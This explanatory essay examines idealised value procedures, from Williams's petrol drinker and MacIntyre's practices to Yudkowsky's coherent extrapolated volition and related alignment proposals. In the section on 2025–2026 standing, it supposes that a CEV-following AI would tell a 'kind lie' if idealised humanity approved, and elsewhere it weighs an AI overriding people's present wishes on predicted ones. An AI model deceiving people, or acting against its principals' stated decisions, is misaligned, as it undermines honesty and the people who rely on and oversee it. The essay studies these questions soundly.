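# Idealised Value Procedures and Their Dependence on Human Practices

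## What idealised value procedures are, and the problem that practices pose

An idealised value procedure is a rule for working out what is valuable for a person or a group. The rule specifies improvements to people as they are, such as more information or more time to think, and treats whatever the improved people would value as authoritative. Philosophers have based accounts of well-being, reasons for action and morality on such rules, and in 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one, coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Much of the difficulty comes from the values people start with. People get much of what they value from shared activities such as medicine, friendship, music or mathematics, which exist because of particular histories and bodies and could have been different.

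The simplest case for idealising comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981), he describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams grants that the man would be acting rationally relative to his false belief if he mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it, and that his wanting gin would explain why he drank. But Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. The first applies to the petrol drinker if he wants "what is in this bottle", and the second if he wants gin. Someone may also have a reason he doesn't know about, because he lacks a fact that bears closely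 on what he wants.

Asking "what would I want if I knew better?" therefore allows for error without bringing in any standard foreign to the man himself, since nobody has to show him that gin is good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two more everyday cases. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would have a miserable marriage. Another person would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Actual desire is misguided in the first case and missing in the second, and in both it seems right to look to what the person would want with a better grasp of the options.

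The petrol case, though, is easier than most, because the man's wish for gin stays the same while his belief about the bottle changes, so everyone can see what the mistake was. Deliberation as Williams describes it involves much more than correcting false beliefs. People work out how to fit several aims together, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagination can also remove a desire, as when someone who has been promoting a scheme properly pictures what it would be like, perhaps for the first time, and stops wanting it. Williams accepts that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he counts this vagueness as a merit in a theory of practical reasoning. A procedure that is supposed to give an answer about what is valuable needs a somewhat clearer boundary.

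### The general form

Write *s* for the starting state: a person's beliefs, desires, loyalties and habits of judgement as they now stand. Write *I* for the idealising operation, which turns *s* into an improved state *I(s)*. Finally, let *V* be a rule for reading values off the improved state. What is valuable for the person in state *s* is then

*V(I(s))*.

In the petrol case, *s* contains a man's wish for gin and his false belief about what is in the bottle. *I* corrects the belief, and *V* picks out what he would then want to drink.

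Each step involves choices. Williams includes patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects in the starting state, as well as desires. For a group, *s* covers many people, so *V* needs some way of combining them.

The best-known version of *I* is full information. As Sobel describes it, the theorist takes an actual agent and improves the agent's knowledge of the world and of what each of her options would be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, under which one thing is better for a person than another if she would prefer it for its own sake, moral considerations aside, when fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others, developed or endorsed similar accounts.

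The *V* at the end causes difficulties. A father may understand every consequence of giving his daughter a kidney and still want to do it. His informed preference hardly shows that losing a kidney is good *for him*. A theory of well-being therefore has to count some informed desires and exclude others, and Sobel concedes that philosophers have found it difficult to say which.

Some related theories rely on the reactions of an outsider. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups theories that characterise morality by the responses of certain kinds of individual, among them an ideal observer or a god. *V(I(s))* differs because it derives the improved judge from the actual person, so changing *s* may well change the judge.

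### Detecting value and making it

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is intrinsically valuable for an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation. Evaluative attitudes include desires, endorsements and commitments. "For an agent" means that the thing gives that agent reasons, which other people may not share.

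Without the words "and because", the definition would also fit the view's main rival, moral realism, which holds that some truths about value stand whatever anyone thinks or would think. A realist could agree that fully informed people would value all and only the valuable things, since facts about value would be among the facts that such people knew. A realist and a subjectivist might therefore agree on which things are valuable but disagree about whether ideal judges *detect* that value or their attitudes *make* things valuable. Sobel calls this the contrast between tracking and grounding. On a subjective account of well-being, the right sort of desire must ground the truth about what is good for someone, not merely track it.

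David Enoch, a critic of the subjectivist side, compares idealisation to maintaining a watch, in an analogy that Sobel quotes. If you use a watch to find out the time, it makes sense to keep the battery charged and the mechanism clean, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it ten o'clock, you would lose that reason for maintenance, since any reading would be right. Yet, as Enoch points out in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, philosophers who think that our responses constitute the facts about value rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some. Sobel answers by comparing idealisation to a careful ice cream tasting. To find someone's favourite flavour, a tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is about equally hungry each time and varies the order. These precautions give her a more accurate idea of what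 each flavour is like to eat, and they make sense even if only her own liking could make one flavour the best for her.

Metaethical constructivists also reject the independent truths that realists posit. Sharon Street, quoted in Schwartz and Velasco (2019), holds that a normative claim is true by virtue of "being entailed from within the practical point of view", the outlook of someone who already values things.

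### Practices and internal goods

The idea of a practice comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's book *After Virtue* (1981), which uses the word in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from the book, describes a practice as a coherent, complex and socially established form of cooperative activity, partly defined by its standards of excellence. In trying to meet those standards, people realise goods internal to the activity and extend both their powers to achieve excellence and their ideas of what they are aiming at. MacIntyre counts chess, football, architecture and farming as practices, along with the sciences, the historian's work, painting, music, and making and sustaining a family. He excludes tic-tac-toe, throwing a ball with skill, bricklaying and planting turnips.

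MacIntyre explains internal goods with the example of a bright seven-year-old who wants candy but has no interest in chess. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing a weekly game and another fifty cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is hard but possible. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating works. With luck, the child eventually starts to care about what chess itself offers, which MacIntyre describes as a particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. From then on, a child who cheats defeats only himself or herself.

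The candy is an external good, as money and prestige are for adult players. Chess brings such goods only through accidents of social circumstance, and there are always other ways to get them. The skill and imagination are internal goods, for two reasons. We can specify them only in terms of chess or another game of that specific kind, and with examples from such games. We can also recognise them only through the experience of taking part, so people without that experience are not competent to judge them. MacIntyre adds that external goods, once won, are somebody's property, and typically the more one person has, the less there is for others. Achieving an internal good benefits everyone in the practice, as when Turner transformed the painting of seascapes. In an example from Blunden's (2026) *Alasdair MacIntyre's Virtue Ethics*, solving a hard problem in medical science is an internal good,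 and the Nobel Prize that may follow is an external one.

The difference matters for an idealised value procedure. If my improved self wants money, many activities could supply it, but if my improved self wants what chess players get from chess, then chess, or something very like it, has to exist.

### Three ways for values to depend on practices

"Values depend on practices" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

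The mildest is a claim about *origin*: people acquire their values by growing up in practices. A woman may love string quartets only because her parents played them. Idealisers can accept this. They already expect the starting state *s* to be a product of accident, and *I* is meant to remove what rests on error and keep the rest, wherever it came from. Williams's condition, for example, disqualifies desires for depending on false belief, not for their origin. But people with different upbringings start from different states and may end up with different values even after every improvement. The procedure could then still give each person an answer, but there would be no single answer for all of humanity.

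A more fundamental claim, about *constitution*, is that some values consist partly in practices. For example, the good of a fine chess combination consists partly in the existence of chess. If so, *V(I(s))* may contain goods that make no sense where the practice is absent, no matter how much an improved person would want them.

*I* also faces a problem. If only participants can recognise internal goods, then giving someone all the facts about music will not tell her what musicians value in it. She would have to become a musician, or at least learn what musicians have to teach, and much the same is true of every other practice she is to judge. Practices also change, and MacIntyre says that their goals are never fixed for all time. Medieval painters of saints treated the face as an icon and did not ask whether it resembled anyone, some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters sought resemblance,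 and Rembrandt made the naturalistic portrait into a kind of icon that nobody could previously have conceived. What would a fully informed painter of saints have wanted from portraiture? One can stipulate that full information includes the later history of painting, but then what the idealised painter wants still depends on how the practice actually developed.

The third claim is that practices give certain values their authority over us. MacIntyre writes that to enter a practice is to accept the authority of its standards and to accept that one's own performance falls short of them. A newcomer who won't admit that she cannot yet judge music correctly will never learn to hear Bartók's last quartets. The standards remain open to criticism, but a beginner has to start from the best ones so far, and MacIntyre thinks this rules out every subjectivist analysis of judgement within practices. An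 idealising subjectivist will reply that the beginner's improved self would endorse the standards too, and perhaps it would. The dispute is again about the order of explanation. Either the quartets are good because an improved listener would endorse them, or she would endorse them because she had learned to judge by standards that already had authority.

A practice can have authority over someone without constituting the good it serves, and the reverse is also possible. Patients sometimes recover without a doctor, so health does not consist in medicine, yet a medical student would be foolish to set her own opinions against the profession's standards from the first day. The goods of chess do consist partly in chess, but the game has no authority over a person who doesn't care for it.

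Williams's example of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James, tests how far this authority could extend. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that if Owen could not deliberate from his own motivations to enlisting, the claim that he has a reason to enlist is false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. MacIntyre's remarks about authority concern those who enter a practice, so they need not contradict Williams, but they leave open what could give an outsider a reason to enter.

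If constitution or authority holds for much of what people value, idealisers face two questions. One is how far the resulting values reach. Suppose *I* works perfectly on people raised among families, hospitals and orchestras, and *V* yields a set of values. Do those values hold for communities without these things, or for a future in which the practices have died out or changed into something else? The answer may well be yes for relief from pain, which seems to need no practice, but it is much less clear for the goods of chess or portraiture.

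The other question concerns the procedure itself. Somebody has to choose *I* and *V*, and so has to prefer a calm hour to an angry one, or informed desires to inherited loyalties. If she chooses using reasons she already accepts, she is drawing on her own starting state, and perhaps on the practices she hoped to avoid relying on. Otherwise she would need a reason-independent standpoint, a position from which one can choose values, or a procedure for fixing them, without relying on any reason already accepted. Williams denies that we can define a notion of rational action that is independent of the agent's existing motivations. If he is right, does an idealised value procedure implicitly require a standpoint that nobody can occupy, or is something weaker enough?

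## How coherent extrapolated volition and related proposals work

Philosophers who appeal to fully informed desires rarely have to say how anyone would work them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a goal that engineers could one day give to a machine, so he had to say more about whose desires count, what improves them and when to stop. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) divides building what he calls a Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal stable while the system rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the system to do, and finding a framework for goals that doesn't accidentally wipe out the human species. CEV concerns only what the system should do, not the engineering. Yudkowsky treated the proposal as provisional, expecting the paper to go out of date within weeks and allowing that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

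### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Giving Fred box A doesn't seem to help him, and Yudkowsky offers four ways of explaining why. Fred would be disappointed with A and happier with B. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box containing the diamond all along, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

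In *V(I(s))*, the starting state *s* contains Fred's wish for a diamond and his wrong guess, *I* replaces the guess with the truth, and *V* gives the box he would then choose. All four descriptions give the same answer here, but they aren't equivalent. Disappointment and regret are later reactions, the wish for "the box containing the diamond" is part of what Fred wants now, and the informed choice is one he never makes. Someone whose parents push her into music may end up with no regrets, though nothing she wanted beforehand would have led her to it. CEV relies mainly on the informed choice and uses predictable regret as a reason to hold back.

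A friend who knows Fred's volition must still decide how to act on it. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, let him look inside, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. To choose, the friend would need to know what Fred thinks about being helped.

Yudkowsky then asks Fred the harder question of what a Friendly AI's code should look like. Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of AI. To answer, he would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he can't yet ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. He would probably write different AIs depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not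 know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from Fred's brain state to a conclusion about his volition "the dynamic". He proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far to trust its results. *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, his volition about bananas has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, and how firm the steps towards it were. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

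Yudkowsky thinks friends shouldn't go beyond short distance when extrapolating each other's volition. People are poor at this kind of extrapolation and too keen to interfere in others' lives for their own good, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a genie that would warn Fred about a deadly wish and then grant it anyway. CEV therefore gives the AI latitude that he denies to friends and politicians, and the case for doing so depends on the AI being much better than they are at predicting what Fred would come to think.

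### Whose minds, and improved how

The input is everyone alive when the AI starts, which in 2004 meant about six billion people. Yudkowsky imagines a model of each mind, as detailed as the task requires. He includes everyone partly for fairness, since programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who have done nothing to earn a larger vote, and partly to give people no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. To test the idea, he imagines exchanging advice with al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and honestly want not to ruin the future. Neither side could persuade the other to extrapolate only its own group, secular Americans for him and Muslims for them. Each would advise the other to distrust his present self and include the whole world, so Yudkowsky follows that advice himself.

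CEV must also define who counts as "everyone". A six-month-old's volition, extrapolated on its own, might not include growing into an ordinary adult, because that plan comes from the infant's parents and genes. Yudkowsky therefore lets other people's volitions influence what happens to infants, and he would let the extrapolated majority decide the status of chimpanzees. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists membership of this group as one of several free parameters that designers could set differently to produce different versions of CEV. They must decide whether to include people with severe dementia, patients in a vegetative state, foetuses and embryos. Bostrom also warns that a group consisting only of humans might be ungenerous to other animals and to digital minds. The group could later vote to admit others, but those outside would depend on its members' goodwill.

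Yudkowsky defines CEV as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together.

*Knowing more* covers the case where Fred is wrong about which box holds the diamond. But Yudkowsky classes Fred's volition as muddled if he adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be bewildered to find box A empty.

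*Thinking faster* covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking *smarter*, with more neurons or computing power, which he admits is an arbitrary decision. The more a person's thinking is enhanced in this way, the further the extrapolated person is from the present one.

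*Being more the people we wished we were* differs from the other improvements because it can correct a desire without adding any fact or calculation. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reasons are rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger even after Fred stops believing in celestial beings, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition, at medium distance, does not include the killing.

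Fred's own ideal of himself overrules his desire here, and he got that ideal from the Islets through a myth. The clause works well because Fred's culture gave him a gentle ideal. If a man had learned to admire ruthlessness and wished he had more of it, the same clause would make him more ruthless unless another clause intervened. Yudkowsky suspects that most people wish to be better, but he calls his own evidence for this "worthless reasoning", and he takes seriously the possibility that only 20 per cent of humanity would turn out to care about niceness.

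*Having grown up farther together* means that the AI has to predict how people would influence one another, rather than extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky wants this both for accuracy and because he thinks social forces contribute to niceness. Some influences may not deserve to be carried forward, and his example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

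This clause partly answers MacIntyre's claim that only participants can recognise the goods internal to a practice. Yudkowsky describes the ideal result as what would happen if someone gave you new knowledge, had you sit and think for a year, and checked your opinions after you had grown up for another fifty. That is long enough to take up a practice such as playing the cello, but the AI would have to predict which practices those fifty years contained, and a history with orchestras might well lead to different wishes from a history without them. Yudkowsky also discusses requiring that the models not be detailed enough to be conscious people, which he worries might bias the extrapolation or even stop it from starting. If a listener has to hear Bartók's quartets to judge them, the AI would have to predict her judgement using a model that hears nothing.

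### Agreement before action

*V* has to combine the wishes of billions of extrapolated people. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made and nobody can predict. In other cases the AI acts on *coherence*, which he defines as strong agreement on a point between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on that point, with no strong disagreement to counter it. A simple majority is not enough, and a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent.

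Yudkowsky's paper originally made it easier for extrapolated people to stop something than to start it. Distance and spread weaken an instruction to do something much faster than an instruction not to do something. If our unimaginably distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

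He partly withdrew these rules within days. They could make it very hard for humanity to vote away a badly designed first system, because the requirement to compromise would also apply to decisions about whether to keep that requirement. He left the rules in the text but moved them to a list of features that a good society might want, and said that the first system should include them only if they don't make that system hard to replace.

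Yudkowsky gives a few reasons to hope for some coherence among people's wishes. Hatreds between opposed groups cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Better information and clearer thinking also remove disagreements that rest on mistakes. Critics have long disputed whether reflection leads people to agree at all.

If the volitions are too chaotic, Yudkowsky would first let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and test two orders of evaluation. He wouldn't let it search through every possible method, since it could then force agreement where there is none. If the volitions are still too chaotic, the AI must leave the problem pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing that humanity wants in the relevant sense.

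### Handing the method back

The end of the definition requires the extrapolation to proceed, and its results to be read, as we ourselves would wish. Yudkowsky explains the need for this by considering programmers who extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. The programmers relied on a judgement they already had, that compassion is good and hatred is bad, and other people have such judgements too. He would rather have the AI extrapolate that judgement along with the rest. So before it works out which AI Fred's volition would want, the AI checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition.

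The same applies to the method as a whole. Write *I₀* for the programmers' first method, and let *C* read off from an improved state which method the improved people would choose. The AI can then compute

*I₁* = *C*(*I₀*(*s*)), *I₂* = *C*(*I₁*(*s*)),

and so on until the method stops changing. Yudkowsky insists on this order because a circular definition would be empty. Nobody can find out what "flongy" means by asking what they would mean by it if they were flongier. A person *can* ask what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, and then put the question again to the wiser self that results, keeping track of the distance. The climb has to start from the person's current self, he writes, because "your volition cannot reach down like a skyhook and lift up the extrapolation".

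People can therefore revise every part of the method except the fact that the process began with *I₀*. A method's endorsement of itself doesn't show that it is good. Yudkowsky jokes about a dynamic that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. If the decoded leaves happened to favour leaf-decoding, that method would be stable too. He admits that different satisfactory starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each best by its own criterion, and he doesn't mind much as long as the result is a good place to live. But "good" here is his own word, used before any extrapolation. He seems to accept this, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. He doesn't claim a standpoint free of all prior reasons, and whether that first decision would need one is a further question.

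In *Indirect decision theory*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a similar handover for decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. He weighs the reasons for humans to settle the subject themselves and says he is not yet convinced that we can't delegate it to an AI.

### A starting process with an off switch

Yudkowsky distinguishes two purposes for CEV that he says he had run together when he first wrote the essay. The first is CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a way of asking what solution we want. Humanity's volition might then replace it with a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure, a constitution or a god. The second is CEV as what he calls a Nice Place to Live, which is one possible answer to that question. Many readers take CEV in this second sense, as a future in which an AI runs the world according to our improved wishes. Yudkowsky offers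 some ideas for such a future, such as a small set of background rules that anyone could learn. He keeps them out of the first system because they are complicated guesses and would be easier to add later than to remove.

The distinction lets him answer people who want the AI to grant each individual's own volition. He argues that a collective starting process can later choose an individualist society, but an individualist process can't become collective, because no single volition has the power to rewrite the rules by which all of them interact. The programmers would therefore have to get those rules right at the first attempt, since they couldn't be changed later.

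He takes the same position on rights. One questioner worried that an extrapolated majority of 80 per cent might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky agrees that this is a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the first system. If he listed ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong. He expects the successor system to have a bill of rights, and people to say afterwards that such rights should never have been subject to a vote.

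The remaining safeguard is the Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who approves or rejects the predicted outcome before anyone irrevocably starts the AI. Yudkowsky is unsure whether a judge will be necessary and leaves that question to a future theory of verification. The programmers may switch the system off at any point before the final decision, but they may not steer it. If the first design fails, he would allow them about three attempts in all, because programmers who tried sixteen designs to find one they liked would be choosing the outcome themselves.

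Yudkowsky is certain that something about a good future would horrify us, just as an American from 1800, shown America in 2000, might be glad that slavery had ended and still recoil from interracial marriage. The judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, yet Yudkowsky's main protection for the outvoted 20 per cent is a judge who can look at the outcome and reject it. Bostrom discusses a similar review, in which a separate AI that only answers questions reports what the powerful one will do. *Superintelligence 25*, an online reading guide to his book, notes that this review might prevent a catastrophe, but might also reveal things that make the project's sponsors less willing to defer to the result.

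Bostrom's case for CEV in *Superintelligence* largely follows Yudkowsky's. He argues that the AI would go to the source of human values, so nobody has to draw up a complete list of them and mistakes in present morality need not become permanent. A small group of programmers would have less influence over the result, which gives other groups less reason to race to build an AI first. Humanity would also keep control of its own future. Bostrom compares CEV with a design he calls moral rightness, in which the AI uses its superior understanding to find out what is right and then does it. According to a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, he suggests that such an AI could fall back on CEV, or shut itself down, if it found no suitable non-relative moral truths. He adds that designers need reliability more than perfection, much as Yudkowsky says that the programmers must try to be perfect but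 need not succeed.

A moral realist might welcome that order, with moral truth first and volition as the fallback. Yudkowsky thinks CEV already provides for realism, because the extrapolation would include any moral argument that every open-minded listener would accept. This covers only the moral truths that human reflection would reach.

CEV is a proposal about what AI to build, and a person could support it while rejecting the related theory of what makes things valuable. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates the two. On the normative theory, someone who asks "what is right?" is asking, so far as the question means anything, what we would conclude if we extended our present way of making decisions under improved conditions. That is close to idealising subjectivism. Yudkowsky describes the answer he would give under CEV's conditions as the only thing he can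 call the right answer, but he also says that a working CEV would have no moral authority and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it. These remarks are consistent if the first is about an ideal and the second is about a machine's approximation to it for a whole population. He hopes the machine would supply emergency first aid to civilisation and leave people to work out their philosophy for themselves, until they are wise enough to vote directly.

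### Three neighbouring proposals

The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* uses Bostrom's term for any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. CEV is one such attempt, and several later proposals changed its input or the operation it performs on that input.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a goal precise. He later described the aim as writing code that would output the value of an outcome if somebody ran it for an extremely long time. Nobody runs the code in practice. It defines hypothetical people who deliberate until their views converge adequately, and the AI has to reason about what they would conclude. Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and not obviously cause a disaster,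 a bar he called "not terrible". He didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. One difficulty is that a system could become dangerously powerful before it can reason about such an abstract definition.

Christiano's design leaves most of metaethics to the deliberators, and a commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* considers this an advantage. The commenter asks the speaker about people who want to freeze their moral views against further reflection because of their social environment, especially competition for status. The same question applies to CEV, because if the AI extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated, those who want no further reflection might get none.

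*Ambitious value learning* aims to have an AI learn and then optimise a person's true utility function, a single scale that ranks every possible outcome. This is difficult because people's behaviour reflects both what they want and the mistakes they make. A man who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has argued that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions without making assumptions about how rational they are. Christiano considered an easier version in which the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, turning the table into a reasonable account of what the person wants is very hard.

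Anyone who thinks that values depend on practices faces a worse problem. A commenter on Oleg Trott's forum post *Alignment* recounts an exchange between Wei Dai and Rohin Shah. Dai objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so an AI couldn't learn one complete utility function by placing a person in many virtual environments with false memories. Shah agreed that anyone who believes this should consider the whole framework doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility. The premise may be too strong. People keep some of their values through large changes in their lives, and the argument works only if the values that matter are among those that change.

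Armstrong's 2019 proposal builds a utility function from a person's preferences, rather than assuming that a finished one is waiting to be discovered. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, while humans supply the assumptions and the rules for combining preferences. Armstrong begins with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations along one dimension inside a person's own mental model. Examples are "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. People also have preferences about their preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the AI sorts all these by level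 and combines them from the top level down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has one utility function.

Armstrong's scheme handles cases like Fred's box. Someone wants to date a particular person because she thinks it would make her happy and respected. The AI counts happiness and respect as her preferences, and it steers her away from the relationship if she is deluded about its effects. Higher-level preferences can also conflict. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could keep reinforcing itself until it crowded out the rest. Armstrong therefore always keeps an initial way of combining preferences, which higher-level preferences can modify only in specified ways. Yudkowsky would let humanity's volition replace the whole method. Compared with that, Armstrong's approach offers some protection against runaway loops but gives the designers' first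 choices more lasting weight. Armstrong accepts this and aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one.

Armstrong still has to extend a few thoughts about riches and alleys into a ranking of all possible worlds. A critic pointed out that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea which physical systems have them, and Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet fill such gaps. His later work addresses the general problem, which AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduces with the question of how an AI that can recognise pictures of hot dogs should classify a new combination of sausage and bread.

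| Proposal | Input | Idealising operation | Stopping rule | Where human practices enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | Everyone alive when the AI starts | More knowledge, faster thought, closeness to one's own ideals, growing up together | When medium-distance wishes cohere; otherwise the AI fails safely | Present minds, people's ideals, and the predicted shared history |
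| Christiano's indirect normativity (2012) | Hypothetical people defined by code | Very long deliberation | When their views have converged adequately | What the deliberators already value and how they argue |
| Ambitious value learning | A person's behaviour | Assumptions that separate wants from mistakes | When one utility function accounts for the behaviour | The life experiences behind the behaviour |
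| Armstrong's synthesis (2019) | One person's partial preferences at about one moment | Sorting, weighting and combining, guided by the person's higher-level preferences | When every level has gone into one utility function | The mental models in which people make comparisons |

### Standing in 2025 and 2026

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant method for training current AI systems. People rate a model's answers, and their ratings shape its later behaviour. Unlike CEV, which developers do not use to train current systems, this method draws on people's preferences roughly as they are, with little idealising beyond the instructions given to the raters.

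The idea has lasted longer as a point of reference. Trott, writing in about 2024, suggested telling a language model to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought, and a commenter congratulated him on reinventing CEV for one person. Another commenter thought CEV-like ideas were still common enough among alignment writers to warrant a long list of objections, and compiled one. A third was willing to keep CEV as a signpost, with the AI extrapolating using only moderately superhuman resources and stopping while the answer still makes sense, since there may be no single answer at the limit. This is close to Yudkowsky's preference for medium-distance extrapolation.

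Kazeev and Phan include CEV among six objections they think they have to answer. Like CEV, they look to what people aspire to rather than what people reward in the moment. But they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, and that nobody can apply it without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. As a fixed minimum, they propose that an AI aim at competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they argue almost any set of goals needs to succeed. They also argue that accuracy and competence are already built into CEV's "knew more" and "thought faster", and that developers can check them today.

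The two proposals differ on honesty. If an AI following CEV concluded that idealised humanity would approve of a kind lie, it would tell it, while an AI with the floor would not. Yudkowsky's objection to a bill of rights also applies to the floor, since whoever writes it may get part of it wrong and leave no way to vote that part out. Kazeev and Phan want the floor to stay open to public challenge and revision, which weakens the objection. But the challengers would be people as they are now, judging by the standards they already have.

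Other recent writers also appeal to people's higher aims but don't seek a single extrapolated answer. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing without imposing a single idealised picture of it. Users could authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. Fred, for example, might ask for help with his hatred of Steve. The present Fred has to agree to this help, whereas CEV relies on an AI's prediction of what a better Fred would say.

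## Whether choosing the idealisation requires a standpoint outside all reasons

An idealised Fred's opinion should count only if the idealisation improved him. A drug, a blow to the head or a skilled brainwasher could also change his values and leave him just as sure of the new ones. If any of these replaces *I*, *V(I(s))* still gives an answer. An idealised value procedure therefore needs a criterion for distinguishing improvement from damage. A moral realist can say that improvements bring people closer to the true values, but an idealising subjectivist can't, because she thinks there are no true values apart from what the procedure delivers.

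In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) explains why this is harder for people than for some imaginable machines. Suppose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into the goal slot of a robot called Clippy. They could add to Clippy's knowledge and intelligence, then check that the goal was still in the slot. But they could also have read the slot at the start, so they would have no need to idealise Clippy to find out what it values. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. Their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealisers hope to get coherent values out of the tangle. Idealisers can't require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged, because on their view her values are whatever the procedure produces.

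### Insight and mind-hacking

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information. No human brain could hold it, so he gives this version, "galaxy Joe", a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that seem to flow. They are computing something for which Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe warily says it is kind of like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

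Joe would agree if he went through the same enlargement, but this can't settle whether to trust the enlargement, because he would also agree if it had ruined his judgement.

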